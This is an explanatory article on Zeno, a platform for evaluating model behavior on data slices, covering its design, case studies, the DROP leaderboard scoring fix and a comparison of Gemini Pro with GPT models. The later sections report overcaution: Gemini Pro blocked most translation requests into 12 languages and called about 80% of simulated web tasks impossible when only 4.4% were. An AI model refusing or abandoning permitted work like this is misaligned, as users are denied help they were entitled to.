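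This reply is convincing for many real models but less so for the fake review task. If an AI is right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, a developer can add a rule that reverses its answers on those reviews, without retraining the model or warning users. Real models rarely do that much worse than chance on such an easily defined group. If accuracy on the group were 50%, reversing the answers would not improve it, and a warning would help only if the user knew something that the model didn't. Descriptions are therefore most useful when people are good at the items the model gets wrong, as with the woodpeckers.

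### From the experiment to real use

The experiment probably exaggerates how often descriptions would matter. A third of the items came from the two weak subgroups. For the AI to have been 90% accurate overall, as participants were told, those subgroups could have made up only about one item in 13. Users would then have had far fewer errors to correct. The descriptions may also have helped partly by correcting the false impression that the 90% figure gave. The researchers argue that the figure shouldn't affect their comparisons because everyone who used the AI saw it. However, only some of those people were also warned about where the AI failed.

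The descriptions were also correct by design, but a developer has to discover failures and can be wrong about them, as many students in Cabrera's study with Johnson were. A false description could persuade users to override correct answers. The software must also determine when to show a description. Counting the words in a review is easy, but a warning about thin glasses frames would require a way to detect them.

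The participants were online workers who earned $2 for about 15 minutes and had little expertise in the tasks. They seem to have made an effort, since those without AI did slightly better on the reviews than people in an earlier study that paid a bonus for accuracy. A radiologist, by contrast, may already know where a diagnostic model tends to fail, or may act more cautiously after a warning because a mistake could harm a patient.

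Behavior descriptions are also unusually easy to write for classification, because each answer is either right or wrong. Cabrera and colleagues expected descriptions of a captioning model to cover things like grammar and the objects it mentions. Descriptions are harder still to write for longer text, because a language model's answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a warning about the whole answer would not identify which sentence to doubt.

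## Zeno, from research software to evaluation platform

Cabrera's earlier tools each handled a narrow range of models. FairVis needed tabular data and yes-or-no predictions, and AIFinnity dealt with images and text. Zeno was meant to work with almost any model. Before designing it, Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, from data scientists to the heads of small companies, about how they evaluated their models.

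### What the practitioners needed

All 18 practitioners tried to improve aggregate metrics. They also tried their models on real-world cases, because a model with good scores could still do badly once customers used it. Eleven invented inputs to look for failures. Ten had built test sets for particular behaviors, such as the common typing mistakes that a voice assistant company checked before each release. None of the ten used a standard framework, and they wrote their own tools because existing ones mostly didn't support their data or models. The other eight wanted to test in more detail than they did.

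Every practitioner also updated their models, and an update can cause new failures. One speech training company needed to detect words like "um", so it switched from Google's transcription service to Amazon's when an update stopped Google's from picking them up. Teams ran their tests inconsistently and in different tools, so they often lost the record of how earlier versions had performed.

Fourteen said they had difficulty explaining a model's performance to managers and other colleagues. At one company, managers often based decisions on a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, although clients needed different balances of the two.

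Cabrera and colleagues recruited interviewees through social media, company contacts and referrals from earlier interviewees, so the counts don't show how common these problems are in the profession. The problems explain the four goals for Zeno: it should handle any kind of model and data, let users define the behaviors they care about, track performance across versions, and work for people who don't program.

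### How the framework works

The 2023 version of Zeno has a Python interface for programmers and a visual interface that anyone can open in a web browser. The programmer writes up to four kinds of function:

| Function | What it computes | Example for a speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's output for each input | A transcript of each recording |
| Metric | One number for any set of examples | Average word error rate |
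| Distill | A new column of information about the examples | The loudness of each recording |
| Transform | Altered copies of the inputs | The same recordings with added noise |

Only the first two are required. Distill functions let users search by features that the original data didn't record, but a program must be able to calculate those features, which is easy for loudness and much harder for sarcasm.

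Zeno runs these functions and stores the results. The visual interface shows the examples next to the model's outputs, with a chart of each column. If the user selects the quietest recordings in the loudness chart, the other charts, the examples and the metric change to cover only those recordings. The user can save the selection as a slice, Zeno's name for a subgroup. A second screen compares slices across models or versions. For each slice, Zeno fits a straight line to the metric across versions and shows a warning arrow if the line falls significantly.

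The paper's simplest example is a model that tells cats from dogs and is less accurate on dogs with pointy ears. To keep watch on this, the user would:

1. Select the images of dogs with pointy ears and save them as a slice.
2. Choose accuracy as the metric.
3. Add the slice to a report and set a test that expects accuracy above 70%.

If a model fails the test, Zeno marks it in red. The test requires the dataset to have a column for ear shape, so a person or another model has to label the images. If a model does the labeling, its mistakes would put some dogs in the wrong slice.

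The test is also unreliable if the slice is small. With 20 dogs in the slice, a model that is correct on 80% of such dogs in the long run would fail about one time in five, and a model that is correct on only 60% would pass about one time in eight. With 200 dogs, each mistake would happen less than one time in 500. Zeno displays the size of each slice, but the user has to judge whether it is large enough.

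The user must also decide what the threshold is for. A threshold just below the current model's score will catch updates that make the model worse, but it may be far too low for the product. One based on what customers need is a better guide to whether the model is ready for release.

### The four case studies

Cabrera and colleagues next had four practitioners try Zeno on models they were developing or auditing. In the most informative case, the model detected lesions in small patches of mammograms. It was 80% accurate, but its developers struggled to identify where it failed because the 6,635 images came with very little information about the patients. On the advice of medical imaging researchers, the participant used an existing software library to write dozens of distill functions. Filtering on the columns these functions produced showed that the model did much worse on dense tissue,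 which radiologists also find difficult. Many patches turned out to contain no breast tissue, which affected the aggregate metric.

Among dozens of columns, some are likely to seem related to the errors by chance. Tissue density is more credible than most because of the parallel with radiologists, although the participant did not check the pattern on new images.

In two other cases, the participants mainly confirmed what they already suspected. One was developing a model that detects which way a person is speaking, and quickly confirmed that it worked well up to three meters away but much worse at five. The other confirmed that a model for classifying smartphone screenshots did worse on rare types of screen, and noticed some new failures within seconds of opening Zeno.

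The fourth participant, a researcher without a technical background, searched two million images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. All the images the researcher saw for prompts containing "scientist" were of men, and prompts containing "girl" had slightly higher scores for sexual content. But users wrote the prompts, so the patterns partly reflect what they asked for. A better test of the model would give it the same neutral prompt many times.

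Each session lasted an hour, including 15 to 30 minutes of questions about the participant's existing methods. The researchers had helped set up Zeno beforehand, and they did not compare it with another tool. The sessions therefore suggest that Zeno is useful once it is running, but not that people find more failures with it than with a good notebook. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that the studies barely tested Zeno's tracking of performance over time, because all four models were at an early stage.

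### Comparing two speech models

One of Zeno's public demos uses the Speech Accent Archive, which has 2,140 speech samples from 177 countries. According to the Mozilla Foundation's profile of Zeno, the demo compares two transcription models by the speaker's continent or by the age at which they learned English. Everyone in the archive reads the same short English paragraph, so a model can't do worse on one group merely because that group had a harder text.

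The metric is word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "please bring five blue plastic bags to the train station" and the model transcribes it as "please bring nine blue plastic bags to train station now". The model has substituted "nine" for "five", deleted "the" and inserted "now". Three errors in ten spoken words give an error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the model inserts enough extra words.

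Word error rate treats all errors as equally serious. Losing "the" does no harm here, but losing "nine" would get the customer the wrong number of bags. A developer who cares about orders might therefore add a second metric that counts only mistakes in numbers.

The user also has to choose the slices. With an average of 12 recordings per country, most countries have too few to judge a model reliably. If a model has an error rate of 10% on 11 recordings and 100% on a twelfth made with a broken microphone, the country's average is 17.5%. Continents have more recordings, but they combine very different speakers.

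A large slice can also point to the wrong model. Imagine 200 speakers from one continent, of whom 160 learned English as children and 40 as adults:

| | Learned as children | Learned as adults | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| Model B | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Model A has the lower error rate for the continent, but a company whose customers mostly learned English as adults should choose model B.

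Differences between continents are also hard to explain. If speakers from one continent tended to learn English later, the gap may come from age of learning rather than regional accent. The user can compare people who learned at the same age, but this makes the slices smaller again.

Cabrera told the Mozilla Foundation that a developer who finds such a gap might collect more training data from people with the affected accents or find better ways to handle transcription errors. The demo can help identify where these fixes are needed, but recordings of people reading aloud are a poor substitute for a company's own recordings of customers talking.

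### From research software to Zeno Hub

Zeno's code repository dates from February 3, 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The Mozilla Foundation writes that the idea "came to fruition" as Cabrera started the fourth year of his doctorate, which would have been autumn 2022. Both dates can be right if he started programming well before the design was settled.

Cabrera and colleagues published the Zeno paper at the CHI conference in Hamburg in April 2023. The project was part of that year's Mozilla Technology Fund cohort. Besides Mozilla, the paper credits Cisco, Amazon and the National Science Foundation for funding.

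In the Mozilla profile, Cabrera criticized "just calculating one number for accuracy and calling it a day". A generated image, for example, might be sharp but have unrealistic fingers. His aim was to "influence the types of models people are putting out into the world". Behavioral evaluation still uses summary numbers, since accuracy on a slice is an average and a developer with two models must eventually choose one. But it lets the developer decide which averages matter for the product.

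The paper had mentioned plans for ZenoHub, a place where people could share the functions they wrote for Zeno. Zeno Hub became a broader online platform where users explore their results, make charts and publish reports. On October 5, 2023, the developers archived the original Zeno repository and directed users to the new platform.

The original software ran the user's model, whereas users of Zeno Hub upload the model's outputs with a few lines of Python. This makes setup easier, which one case study participant had asked for, and suits commercial language models available only over the internet. But users who want to know how a model handles noisier recordings have to run that test themselves and upload the results. Users also have to send their data to someone else's server, which may be unacceptable for medical images.

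On October 24, Cabrera presented the new platform to prospective applicants for IARPA's research program. In his slides, he argued that benchmarks, human feedback and using one model to grade another share a weakness, because people typically reduce the results to an aggregate metric. He proposed Zeno as a way to find "AI failures and threats" and report them with interactive charts. Anyone interested in applying could attend such an event, so the talk doesn't show that IARPA funded or used Zeno.

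### Testing language models

Cabrera's packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, include Zeno Build, a library for comparing systems based on language models. It came with self-contained examples, so a developer building a chatbot, for instance, could copy the closest one and adapt it. According to SourcePulse's *zeno-build by zeno-ml*, the examples worked with models from OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

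The best evidence of Zeno's practical value comes from Hugging Face's public ranking of language models. In late 2023 the company added DROP, a test in which models read a passage and then count, sort or calculate to answer a question. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* describes how the company's staff found one fault in the scoring and the Zeno team then examined the results of five models in more detail.

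The Zeno team noticed that no model had got any decimal answer right, and that good models that wrote long answers scored lower. The two teams traced both problems to a rule that ended each answer at the first period. The rule cut a correct answer of 12.25 to 12. If a model gave a correct whole number and then began a new line, the rule kept everything up to the next period, and the extra words lowered the score.

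Ending the answers at the first line break instead brought the scores much closer to the models' results on other tests. This was only an approximation, because it could not restore decimals the rule had already cut off. Correct scores would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking until someone produced a better version.

The slices in this case exposed faults in the test, which a model's developer could easily have mistaken for faults in the model. But Zeno's own developers were the ones using it, so the case provides little evidence of how well others would do with it.

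Cabrera also used Zeno in a study with Graham Neubig, a language technology researcher at Carnegie Mellon, and Alex Bäuerle, the lead author of Symphony. In December 2023, shortly after Google released its Gemini models, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared Gemini Pro with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and the open model Mixtral on ten datasets. Neubig proposed the study and wrote much of the paper. Cabrera and Bäuerle helped with the charts and the detailed analysis, and readers could explore the results for each type of task in Zeno.

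These models are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. Gemini Pro was slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the English tasks. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for example, it scored 65% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68%. Gemini Pro chose the last option, D, too often. It also declared about 80% of simulated web tasks impossible when the instructions mentioned that possibility, although only 4.4% were.

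The translation results show how the choice of slice can reverse a ranking. The researchers tested translation from English into 20 languages and scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much its characters and words overlapped with a reference translation. Gemini Pro blocked most requests in 12 languages, which brought its scores there close to zero.

| | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
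|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 languages | 21.7 | 40.0 | 48.2 |
| The 8 languages that Gemini Pro mostly answered | 53.3 | 52.4 | 54.0 |

Gemini Pro scored 0 on translation into Irish, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47, so Gemini Pro was useless to anyone who needed Irish translations. The eight-language slice better shows how well Gemini Pro translated when it did answer. But the researchers defined this slice by Gemini Pro's own behavior, so it leaves out the languages where the model failed most badly.

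Akter and colleagues concluded that Gemini Pro outperformed both GPT models on the eight languages it didn't block. It beat both in five of them, but GPT-4 Turbo had a higher average because it was much better at Magahi and Limburgish, so the conclusion depends on whether one counts languages or averages their scores.

Careful slicing also can't correct mistakes in collecting the outputs. An early draft of the study accidentally used an unofficial version of Mixtral, which the researchers corrected after readers pointed it out. Gemini Pro's score on one programming test was well below the figure Google had reported. The researchers suspected that differences in their instructions to the model caused the gap, but had not confirmed it.

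### Founders and current status

The biography for Cabrera's November 2023 talk with the MLOps Community (Cabrera and Becker) gives his title as "Co-Founder @ Zeno" but names no other founder. A week earlier, he had described the team to IARPA as engineers, designers and researchers at Carnegie Mellon. On the university's website, Cabrera and colleagues also describe Zeno as the work of a university team from machine learning, human-computer interaction and language technologies.

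Zeno's Hugging Face profile has the label "non-profit", but this doesn't establish that anyone registered a non-profit organization. The project's homepage, *AI Evaluation Made Easy*, displays the logos of Mozilla, the National Science Foundation and Carnegie Mellon under "Sponsors and Organizations".

These descriptions don't necessarily conflict, since people can call themselves co-founders of a university project. But none includes the name of another co-founder or a registered company, so it's unknown who the other founders were or whether they incorporated a company. Bäuerle and Neubig worked with Cabrera, but that doesn't show that either was a founder.

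The original code is read-only, but its open-source license still allows anyone to copy and adapt it. The developers of Zeno Hub recommend their hosted service, and people who want to run the platform themselves have to email the team for some of the settings, which would make it harder to use independently if the team stopped replying. An undated status record on Hugging Face shows some of the demos running, including the speech demo, and others stopped with errors. Because the record is undated, it is unclear whether the demos or the hosted service still worked in 2026.
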